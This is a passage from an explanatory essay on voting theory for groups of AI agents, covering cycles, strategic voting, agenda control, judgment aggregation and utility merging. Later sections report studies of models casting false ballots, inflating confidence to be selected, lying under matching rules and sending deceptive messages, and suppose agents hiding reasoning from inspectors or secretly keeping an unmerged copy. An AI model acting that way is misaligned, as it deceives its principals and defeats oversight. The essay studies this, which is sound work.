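To derive it, imagine that each agent gives every language a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the languages by score. Take the scores that Go happens to get. An agent that gives Go a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of scoring Rust lower. From nine such chances one can work out *W*, the probability that at least five agents prefer Go to Rust. The probability is the same for TypeScript, and the two are independent once Go's scores are fixed, so Go beats both with probability *W*². Averaging over all the scores Go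 might get, and counting each language's equal chance of being the winner, gives 3 × the average of *W*². With *m* options, the formula becomes

*C* = *m* × the average of *W*^(*m*−1).

With three languages and three agents, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. The share rises to about 7.8% with nine agents and approaches 8.8% for very large groups. Kim and Shin proved that when the number of voters is odd and at least three, adding an option always lowers the chance of an overall winner. With three or more options, adding two voters also lowers it. Extra options reduce the chance more than extra voters do. With five options and a large electorate, there is no overall winner about a quarter of the time.

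Majority preferences over a long list of options will almost certainly contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for three or more voters under a common model of random rankings. But a cycle among unpopular options does no harm if another option beats them all.

Real voters share some tastes, which usually makes cycles rarer. Agents that run on the same model might share even more. If more than half of the agents have the same ranking, every head-to-head vote follows that ranking, so there can be no cycle.

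Different models can also agree on what is best. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had language models choose between pairs of patients who needed a transplant. Eight of the models preferred the same patient profile to all others. If these eight voted according to their usual choices, that profile would win every head-to-head contest 8–0.

One can't rely on this, however, because a single model's choices may not fit one ranking. The evidence on how well they do is mixed:

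- *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had more consistent preferences and fewer cycles.
- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to the choices that seven recent models made between religions, animals, countries or policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back.
- Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the models' choices were more inconsistent than random noise around a single ranking could explain. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.
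- Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model went through 12 sets of such questions. In 60% of the sets, one ranking agreed with the model's choices at least half of the time on every pair. Only 13% of the sets passed when the researchers raised this threshold to nine times in ten.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A ranking can predict 94% of a model's choices even if some of those choices form cycles among options the model rates about equally. The tests also differ in difficulty. Wasson and colleagues asked about moral trade-offs and used each model's first word as its answer, before it could reason, so their models might have been more consistent if they had been allowed to reason first. Still, swapping the order of the two violations changed either the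 model's ranking or which comparisons contradicted it in 26 of 30 cases, and answers that depend on order are hard to defend as considered preferences.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the cycles arise because a model behaves as if it contained several consistent rankings and drew one of them each time it answered. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On questions of fact, the different rankings seem to reflect confusion. When one model ranked 50 US cities by population, its main ranking placed Denver 41st, but some of its other rankings placed it third.

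If this explanation is right, nine instances of the same model could have nine different rankings, and their votes could form a cycle just as the votes of nine unrelated voters could. Closely related models can also disagree. In the moral dilemmas, the overall rankings of two of Google's Gemma models had a correlation of only 0.06. When agents act for different users, their rankings should differ as much as the users' wishes do, whatever model the agents run on.

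Arrow's framework assumes that each voter has a ranking to submit. Asking each agent for a full ranking of the three languages guarantees a consistent ballot, but the ballot may depend on the order in which the question listed them. The organiser could ask each agent several times, varying the order, and check how much the answers vary.

Averaging the answers can hide the problem. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets and found a tidy ranking for four of the five models. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. An agent with no clear preference between two languages should probably be able to report a tie, which Arrow's conditions allow.

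### Experiments that changed the rule

For a long time, designers of multi-agent systems paid little attention to voting rules. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in 2024 and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting. They then ran one of the first broad comparisons of voting rules. They had ten agents running on the same model each rank the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, then applied different rules to the rankings. They did this with each of eight models, all now long out of date, on three sets of questions.

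The choice between ranking-based rules made little difference. On any given model and set of questions, the accuracies of plurality, the Borda count, ranked-choice voting, ranked pairs and two other rules were within 2.3 percentage points of each other. Voting itself sometimes helped more. On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 was right 75.6% of the time when a randomly chosen agent decided and between 81.9% and 82.5% under the six rules. A single agent that read all ten ballots before deciding did about as well, at 82.1%, but the single agent's accuracy was the first to collapse when the researchers replaced some voters with agents that voted at random.

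Zhao and colleagues point out that their questions mostly have correct answers, while collective decisions often don't. This limits what the experiment can show about the nine agents. If most ballots put the correct answer first, nearly every rule will elect it. The rules can produce different winners when voters want different things, and a test of accuracy doesn't show which rule handles those differences best.

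Later studies compared voting with consensus, in which agents keep talking until enough of them agree on an answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents discuss each problem, all running on the same Llama 3 model but playing different experts. They tried four voting rules and three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents. On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher across three reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher across three knowledge tasks.

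The large advantage for voting comes from only two of the three reasoning tasks. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but 0.2 on the third task, which required several steps of reasoning. The groups also differed in discussion length as well as in decision rule. Agents could vote only after three rounds of discussion, whereas consensus groups could stop as soon as they agreed and took 1.42 rounds on average. Longer discussion alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since adding rounds before a vote slightly reduced accuracy in a separate test. But voting groups also kept several candidate answers under consideration, and that may have mattered more than how they counted the votes.

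Approval voting did much worse than the other voting rules tested in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024). Under this rule, each agent can vote for as many answers as it likes, and the answer with the most votes wins. The agents were so agreeable that they often approved every answer, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision. The paper also tested having a single judge pick the answer. Like voting, this worked better than consensus on logic-based tasks.

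A method that works better for some models may not work better for stronger ones. In tests of legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that voting clearly beat consensus for models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but consensus generally won for models with 30 billion or more. The smaller models tended to go along with whichever argument came first, even when it was wrong. Today's leading models are much more capable than any of those tested, so these results are a poor guide to which method would suit them.

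Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In 23.9% of the cases that began with a disagreement, all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

Their remedy is a rule that averages the probabilities the agents give to each answer and keeps every answer above a threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it refers the question to a person. At a setting designed to keep the correct answer 95% of the time, the rule stopped the system from acting on 81.9% of the unanimous mistakes. However, the researchers set the threshold using earlier questions with known answers, and the nine agents have no such questions for a matter of taste.

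An experiment on transport policy comes closer to their situation. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), language-model agents stood in for 77 communities in Chicago and voted on a list of policies, a choice with no correct answer. The researchers varied only the voting instructions, which told agents to rank five policies, approve up to five, or approve as many as they liked. The first two methods gave similar results, with the same few policies near the top. Unlimited approval spread the votes much more widely and selected at least seven policies that neither of the other methods had.

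The first two methods may have agreed mainly because the agents all ran on one model and could have had similar ideas about what a community wants. The agents also had no stake in whether their favourite policy won. But unlimited approval did badly both here and in the experiment by Kaesberg and colleagues, so a group of agents that uses approval voting should cap the number of options each agent can approve.

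## Setting the agenda and getting truthful votes

Ranked pairs compares all three pairs of languages at once. Many committees instead vote on two options, put the winner up against the next option, and continue until none are left. When majority preferences form a cycle, as on the second profile, whoever sets the order of these votes also decides the result. The three possible orders give three different winners:

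| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rust beats Go | TypeScript beats Rust | TypeScript |
| Go beats TypeScript | Rust beats Go | Rust |
| TypeScript beats Rust | Go beats TypeScript | Go |

The language that enters last always wins. An organiser who wants Go only has to hold it back until the second vote.

Agents that look ahead can change the result, but the organiser can still get any of the three languages by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose the first vote is between Rust and Go, and the winner faces TypeScript. Rust would lose to TypeScript and Go would beat it, so a first vote for Rust is really a vote for TypeScript. Seven agents prefer Go to TypeScript, and if they all vote with the final result in mind, Go wins. By the same reasoning, starting with Go against TypeScript leads to TypeScript, and starting with TypeScript against Rust leads to Rust.

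The group can even choose an option when every agent prefers the same alternative. Suppose there is a fourth option, an outdated version of Go, which every agent ranks just below the current version. If the first vote is the current Go against Rust, Rust wins 6–3. TypeScript then beats Rust 5–4, and the outdated Go wins the final vote against TypeScript 7–2, even though all nine agents prefer the current version.

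### When almost any outcome is possible

An organiser has far more power when options vary along several dimensions. Suppose three agents share a computing budget and must decide how much to spend on testing and how much on documentation, with the rest going to writing code. Each option is then a point in a two-dimensional space. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that majority preferences over such a space can generally be expected to put virtually all points in one cycle, so that some series of majority votes leads from almost any point to almost any other. A single agent that controls the agenda can almost always get the outcome it wants, as Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) put it in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*.

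The theorem requires each voter's preferences to be continuous, meaning that a small change in an option makes only a small difference to how much the voter likes it. It also requires that no two voters' preferences coincide, even within a small region of the space.

The theorem doesn't apply when one point beats all the others. With several dimensions, this takes an unusual balance among the voters, and *Agenda Manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that small changes in preferences can upset it. With a single dimension and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite wins whatever the order of the votes. Copied agents have the same preferences, so if five of nine agents are identical, their favourite point wins every vote. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for agents that serve different principals.

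Real committees don't usually wander from one outcome to another like this. One explanation is that their rules limit which proposals can come up and when. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, responded to McKelvey by studying votes on one dimension at a time. Suppose the three agents want these budgets, and each likes a budget less the further it is from its own ideal:

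| Agent | Testing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 10% |

A vote on testing alone gives the median, 20%, and a vote on documentation alone also gives 20%, regardless of which vote comes first.

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast called this kind of result a *structure-induced equilibrium*, because the rules hold it in place. Agents B and C would both rather spend 30% on each, and they have a majority, but the rules stop them from proposing the two changes together. The budget therefore lasts only as long as the rules do, and B and C have a reason to try to change them.

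Ranked pairs avoids the problem of voting order, since it takes every head-to-head result from one set of ballots. But somebody still has to decide which options go on the ballot. On the second profile, ranked pairs elects Rust, but if the organiser left Go off the ballot, TypeScript would beat Rust 5–4.

Letting every agent add options until a fixed deadline would prevent this, though an agent could then flood the ballot. *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure in which each member must choose between making a proposal and keeping its vote. If more than two want to propose, a random draw picks two of them, and the remaining members vote between the two proposals. This can help produce a single predictable outcome, but with an even number of members, more extreme proposals may also win.

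### Splitting a question into parts

The outcome can also depend on which questions the agents vote on. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a new version of their program. They agree to release it only if it has passed its tests and a rollback (a return to the old version) is possible. Their opinions are:

| | Has it passed its tests? | Is a rollback possible? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
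| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the release that follows from them. Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the agents vote only on the release, so they don't release the new version. Under a *premise-based* procedure, they vote on the two conditions, and because both pass, they release it.

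Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A defendant might be liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and a court could find both by majority while most of its judges thought the defendant was not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so each point passes 2–1 even though all three oppose the purchase.

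List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They require the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No procedure can guarantee this and also meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
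- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that must judge two propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. It is related to Arrow's theorem, but neither follows trivially from the other, as *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* explains.

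A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats the release differently from the two conditions. But agents may disagree about which propositions are the premises. One agent may infer from good tests that the release is safe, while another is sure that the release is unsafe and infers that the tests must have missed something. The group could instead let one agent settle conflicts, which gives up anonymity.

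Supermajority rules do not guarantee completeness. With *k* propositions (counting a proposition and its negation as one), the group's judgments are always consistent if it accepts only propositions with more than (*k*−1)/*k* of the votes. For the three propositions in the release example, a group of nine would need seven votes to accept anything. The group of three would need unanimity, and would have no position on any of the questions.

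The last escape applies when the members can be ordered in a row so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Majority voting then works for any odd number of members, and the group adopts all the judgments of the member in the middle, much as single-peaked rankings give the median voter's favourite. The three agents can't be ordered this way.

The questions can come up months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Agents that keep a shared log of past decisions could contradict themselves in the same way. When a new question depends on old ones, the agents need a rule for whether the old decisions settle the new question or the new vote can reopen the old decisions.

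The discursive dilemma also affects who is responsible for what a group does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that a company or a court can be an agent in its own right if it has beliefs and goals and can act on them. He suggests viewing such groups as a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic hardware. Since a group's view on a question can't always be a function of its members' views on that question, the group may act on a view that no member holds, as when the three workers buy a device that none of them wants to buy. List thinks it may then be wrong to hold only the members responsible, because some responsibility may lie with the group itself and with whoever authorised it or designed its procedure. If the agents' release goes badly, the choice of a premise-based vote would be one thing to investigate.

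### False votes

Agent 2 could stop the release under the premise-based procedure by lying. It thinks the new version has passed its tests but can't be rolled back, so it doesn't want it released. If it votes that the tests failed, that condition loses 2–1 and the new version isn't released.

Ordinary elections create the same temptation. If all agents vote honestly in a runoff on the first profile, TypeScript beats Rust. That is the worst result for the four agents that rank Rust first and Go second. Suppose two of them put Go first instead. The first count is now four for Go, three for TypeScript and two for Rust. Rust drops out, and Go beats TypeScript 6–3. The two agents get their second choice instead of their last because they misreported their preferences.

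Go beats both other languages head to head, so many people would call this an improvement. But it happened only because the Rust agents knew or guessed how the others would vote, and agents can use the same skill to defeat the better option.

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that accepts all possible rankings, always picks one winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter always determines the winner, there is at least one combination of voters' preferences for which a voter gets a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

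Agents can gain by voting falsely even under ranked pairs, the default suggested for the nine agents. On the second profile, ranked pairs elects Rust, the last choice of the three agents that rank Go first. If all three move TypeScript, their second choice, above Go, TypeScript beats both Go and Rust 5–4 and wins.

The theorem doesn't cover how often a false vote helps the voter or how hard it is to find one that does, and voting rules differ greatly in these respects. François Durand simulated elections using people's film ratings from Netflix and checked whether any group of voters could gain by voting falsely. According to Nokia, ranked-choice voting and similar rules were vulnerable in fewer than 5% of elections. The next best rule, a two-round vote, was vulnerable in more than 40%, and plurality in more than 80%.

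Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, studied whether a single voter can gain by voting untruthfully without knowing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to try this under eight rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network saw only partial information, such as the number of first choices for each option. The Borda count was easy to exploit. Ranked-choice voting was hard to exploit, although a voter with full information could often have gained. Overall, the most resistant rules were Minimax and Split Cycle, which always elect the option that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. They didn't test ranked pairs, a close relative that always picks one of Split Cycle's winners.

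The best rule therefore depends on the threat. Ranked pairs is probably a reasonable choice when each agent votes alone and knows little about the others. If one operator runs several of the voters, they can coordinate, so ranked-choice voting may be safer.

Secrecy helps in both cases. If every agent submits a sealed ballot before seeing any other, an agent that wants to vote falsely has to guess which ballot would get the result it wants. This protection is weaker among agents that run on the same model, since an agent may be able to predict the others' ballots by considering how it would vote in their place.

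### Rules that make honesty safe

Each way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem drops one of its assumptions. One is to limit the kinds of preferences that can occur. Suppose the three agents with the computing budget decide only how much to spend on testing, and want 10%, 20% and 70%. If their preferences are single-peaked, the group can adopt the median, 20%, and nobody can gain by lying:

- The agent that wants 10% would like a lower figure. Any report below 20 leaves the median where it is, and a report above 20 can only raise it.
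- The agent that wants 70% would like a higher figure. Any report above 20 changes nothing, and a report below 20 lowers the median.
- The agent that wants 20% already has what it wants.

An average would not have this property. If every agent reported honestly, the average would be 33.3%, but the agent that wants 70% could raise it to 43.3% by reporting 100%.

On the nine agents' first profile, the median rule elects Go, so the four Rust agents get the result they had to lie to get in the runoff. The rule can't be used on the second profile because that profile isn't single-peaked. Copying an agent can also change the median rule's result. Adding two copies of the agent that wants 70% would make the reports 10, 20, 70, 70 and 70, which raises the median to 70.

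The group can instead use chance. Under *random dictatorship*, it draws one ballot at random and adopts that agent's first choice. A ballot has no effect unless the group draws it, and then it decides everything, so there is no reason to put anything but one's real favourite first. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and strict rankings, this is essentially the only honest method that always respects a unanimous first choice. (The draw may favour some agents over others.)

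Getting honest votes with this method has serious drawbacks. On the first profile, Go is the compromise but has the lowest chance of winning, while Rust has the highest (4/9) even though most agents rank it last. An operator can also increase its chances by making copies of its agents.

Payments are a third solution. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, named after three economists, asks voters how much each option is worth to them, picks the option with the highest total, and charges each voter for the loss its report causes to the others. Suppose three companies run the Rust, TypeScript and Go agents, and value the languages like this, in dollars:

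| Company | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust company | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| TypeScript company | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Go company | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 120 | 90 |

Go wins. Without the Rust company, TypeScript would have won and been worth $90 to the other two. They get only $80 from Go, so the Rust company pays $10. By the same calculation, the TypeScript company pays $20 and the Go company pays nothing.

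Suppose the Rust company falsely says that Rust is worth $130 to it. Rust wins, but the others get nothing instead of $90, so the company has to pay $90 for a result that is actually worth $90 to it. Its net gain falls from $30 ($40 − $10) to zero. In general, the payment makes a voter's own gain rise and fall with the group's total, so the voter does best when the mechanism has the correct figures.

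The group can't simply return the $30 to the companies, because they might change their reports to get a larger share. Voters can also cheat together. If TypeScript had two supporters and each claimed a value of $200, TypeScript would win even without one of them, so neither would have to pay. A single company could do the same by registering twice.

The payments must also be in something the voters value. Dollars suit companies, but it isn't obvious what would suit an agent with goals of its own. Computing time is one candidate, but an agent that has nearly finished its work may have no use for more. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which presents a betting scheme for combining models' predictions, assumes that each agent tries to maximise its expected net payout.

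*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a model may have no single valuation to report, because it can rank the same options differently under two prompts. The paper proves that when preferences depend on the prompt, there is always some assignment of prompts that makes honest reporting the worse choice. This is a serious problem if the model's own preferences are supposed to count. It matters less if the agent reports its principal's valuation, which doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded.

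Some evidence suggests that payments influence models even when they exist only in the instructions. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents proposed answers and stated how confident they were. When the instructions rewarded agents only for being selected, and selection depended on confidence, the agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of those that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a payment based on the *Brier score*, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating still did. The reward for selection remained in place, so the experiment tested only a partial remedy.

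### Would AI agents exploit these opportunities?

A committee of people is partly safe from false votes because few members bother to work out which false vote would help them. Agents could do so with little effort. With five options, there are only 120 possible rankings, and an agent that knows the other ballots can write a short program to try them all. Computer scientists have shown that finding a useful false vote can be very hard under some rules, but those results concern the worst cases as elections grow, so they offer little protection to a group of nine.

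It is less clear whether agents would actually vote falsely. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, found no peer-reviewed study that had measured how often language models discover profitable false ballots, so they built a test. It has 600 elections under five voting rules, and a profitable false ballot exists in half of the elections. The prompts ask for an honest vote, a strategic one or something in between. The paper reports no results for any model, but it shows that a voter choosing ballots at random would find a profitable one in 22% of the elections that have one, so a model would have to beat that figure to show any skill.

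The closest evidence comes from matching, in which a central procedure assigns people to places such as schools or jobs based on the rankings they submit. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act as applicants. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences.

Under *random serial dictatorship*, applicants choose in a random order, so lying never helps. The agents were honest 99–100% of the time, compared with 40–60% for people in earlier experiments with different instructions. Under *deferred acceptance*, each place is reserved for its best applicant so far until a better one applies, which also makes honesty safe for applicants. In the markets that allow a close comparison, the agents were honest 95% of the time and people about 55%.

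The *Boston mechanism* makes each acceptance final as soon as it is made, so an applicant rejected by its first choice may find its second choice already full. An applicant can therefore do better by lying about its preferences, and the agents often lied. Those that did mostly got the same place as they would have by telling the truth, or a better one.

This is encouraging for designers, because the agents responded to incentives more reliably than people do. It also means designers shouldn't count on the agents' honesty under a rule that rewards lying. The agents made mistakes when the rules were complicated. Under *top trading cycles*, an agent never gains by lying, but Gemini was typically honest only 70–90% of the time. Under another complicated procedure, agents that lied often ended up worse off. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning turned off, so today's leading models would probably make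 fewer of these mistakes.

Other experiments show that models that can deceive don't always do so. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight models in the position of an adviser who gains if the listener's estimate is too high. Game theory predicts that such an adviser will give deliberately vague advice. The stronger models could calculate the right degree of vagueness when told how many categories to use. Without that instruction, the models added their bias to the true figure, and the listener could subtract it. Honesty also served the adviser better than vagueness in nearly all of these cases, so the experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness serves them better.

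Models also differ in how often they cooperate. In Affonso (2026), 25 models played 38 games, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). A model's developer was the best predictor of its cooperation rate. If honesty in voting varies as much, a rule that rewards false votes would shift power towards principals whose agents run on less honest models.

### Inspecting agents instead of paying them

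People can't read each other's minds, so voting theory relies on incentives to get truthful votes. An inspector can often read an AI agent's instructions and written reasoning, and could reject any ballot that doesn't match them.

*When Agents Lie* suggests that this would catch many lies. Three models played six games over ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. This was true in more than 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. How often a model deceived others depended heavily on the game, ranging from never to almost always, so a clean record in one kind of vote is weak evidence of honesty in another.

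But those agents had to write a plan before they spoke, which may have made their deception unusually visible. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues simulated agents gathering resources and talking freely, with no mention of deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals sent deceptive messages 28.65% of the time, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. An inspector therefore couldn't limit its checks to agents with conflicting goals. An agent can also settle on a false ballot without writing down why, especially if it knows someone will read its reasoning.

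Reading an agent's code is of limited help. The software around the model may be easy to check, but the model itself is a large collection of numbers, and nobody can read a ranking of Rust, Go and TypeScript from them. The inspector could question a copy of the agent in private, where its answer wouldn't affect the vote. But the answers may vary with the wording, and a mismatch between the copy's answer and the agent's vote might come from confusion rather than lying.

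The principals could still lie to their agents, even with a perfect inspector. The company behind the four Rust agents could tell two of them that it prefers Go. Both would then rank Go first in good faith, their reasoning would match their instructions, and Go would win the runoff just as if the agents had lied themselves.

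## Combining utilities or merging the agents instead of voting

After a vote, the agents are still separate, with their own goals, and must vote again on the next question. AI systems might be able to avoid this by building a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing list post, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared this choice to one that companies face. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases *agency costs*, which arise because the people who run a company have their own goals.

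Dai argued that two AI systems could merge without lasting agency costs by building a third system and handing over all their information and assets to it. The new system would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The two systems would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one pursues the agreed goal, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing system is running. Self-modifying systems could instead all adopt the same utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI.

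In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai adds that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would use the same laws among themselves as with people, which would protect people's property.

### Can agents merge without utility functions?

Today's agents may have no utility function to combine. If a language model has goals, it may be impossible to separate them from the rest of the model. Some models' choices also form cycles, as in the experiments with moral dilemmas, and no utility function can represent a cycle. Critics of Dai's argument have said that, without explicit utility functions, AIs could hardly merge more easily than people can.

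Dai has answered that the agents needn't write their utility functions down. If each could isolate the part of its network that scores outcomes, a new system could run both parts and optimise a weighted average of the scores. Dai also expects self-improving AIs to tend to end up with explicit goals, which are harder to manipulate. Even without utility functions, AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The nearest human equivalent may be raising a child together, though Dai expects the AI version to take far fewer resources and be much more effective.

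The last reply seems right, since the nine agents could already write joint instructions for a tenth agent and let it choose the language. But a compromise written in words is harder to check than a weighted average, and the agents may later disagree about what it requires. An agent could also break the deal more easily than a company could by keeping a hidden copy of itself that never merged.

### Harsanyi's theorem

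The main argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns agents that rank lotteries by *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, an agent that values X at 10 and Y at 2 values a coin flip between them at 6.

Suppose that every member of a group ranks lotteries in this way, and the group does too. The theorem, as stated by Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, then has three parts:

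- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Some weights may be negative.
- If the group also rates one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight has to be negative.
- If, in addition, the group strictly prefers a lottery that at least one member prefers and nobody thinks worse, the weights can all be positive.

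The reasoning behind the first part is short. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, the group must value them equally, so its valuation depends only on the members' expected utilities. A coin flip between two lotteries averages each member's expected utilities, and it must average the group's as well. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this for every possible mixture. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led others to publish new ones, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026).)

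The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because utilities show how strongly agents prefer one option to another and rankings don't.

A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people, and warns that any other way of combining their preferences can lead to a choice that is bad for all of them. Take two agents, A and B, and three options:

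| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Value to B | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the agents build a successor whose utility for each option is the lower of A's and B's utilities. It picks Z, which it values at 3, over a coin flip between X and Y, which it values at 1.5. But the coin flip is worth 6 to A and 3.5 to B, so both of them prefer it to Z. A successor that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, would never pick an option over one that both agents prefer.

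*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) extends this result by proving that if a group nearly satisfies the unanimity condition, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the choice is only between X and Y, equal weights give X a total of 11 and Y a total of 8, so the successor picks X. Doubling B's numbers, so that B values X at 2 and Y at 12, wouldn't change B's choice between any two lotteries, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. But the totals would then be 12 for X and 14 for Y, so the successor would pick Y.

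"Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the agents have a common scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale has some independent meaning. The three companies that valued languages in dollars had a common scale, although a dollar may matter more to a small company than to a large one.

An obvious remedy is to rescale each agent's utilities so that its best outcome is 1 and its worst is 0, but the choice then depends on which outcomes the agents include. If they include only X and Y, each outcome totals 1 and they tie. If they also include failing to agree, which is the worst outcome for both agents and worth 0 on their original scales, A values X at 1 and Y at 0.2, while B values X at 1/6 and Y at 1. Y then wins by 1.2 to about 1.17.

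Moral philosophy has a version of the same problem. Harsanyi thought the theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that nothing in the theorem connects its utilities with well-being (recounted in Greaves 2016, *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*). The utilities come from choices between lotteries, so a utility of 10 for A and 6 for B doesn't mean A would benefit more.

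### Bargaining and threats

Bargaining theory avoids the need for a common scale. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree, and measures each party's gain from there. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, requires the solution to meet four conditions:

- Changing either party's scale makes no difference.
- No other available deal is better for both.
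- If the two are in symmetrical positions, they gain equally.
- Ruling out deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway makes no difference.

The only solution that meets all four is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. The deal can be a lottery.

Suppose that disagreement is worth 0 to both A and B. If they choose X with probability *p* and Y otherwise, A expects 2 + 8*p* and B expects 6 − 5*p*. The product is

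(2 + 8*p*)(6 − 5*p*) = 12 + 38*p* − 40*p*²,

which is largest when *p* = 38/80 = 0.475. A then expects 5.8 and B expects about 3.6. Doubling B's scale doubles the product for every *p*, so the best probability is still 0.475.

If the values were in dollars and the agents could pay each other, they wouldn't need a lottery. Under Nash's solution, they would choose X, which has the higher total, and A would pay B $4.50, so that each gains $5.50.

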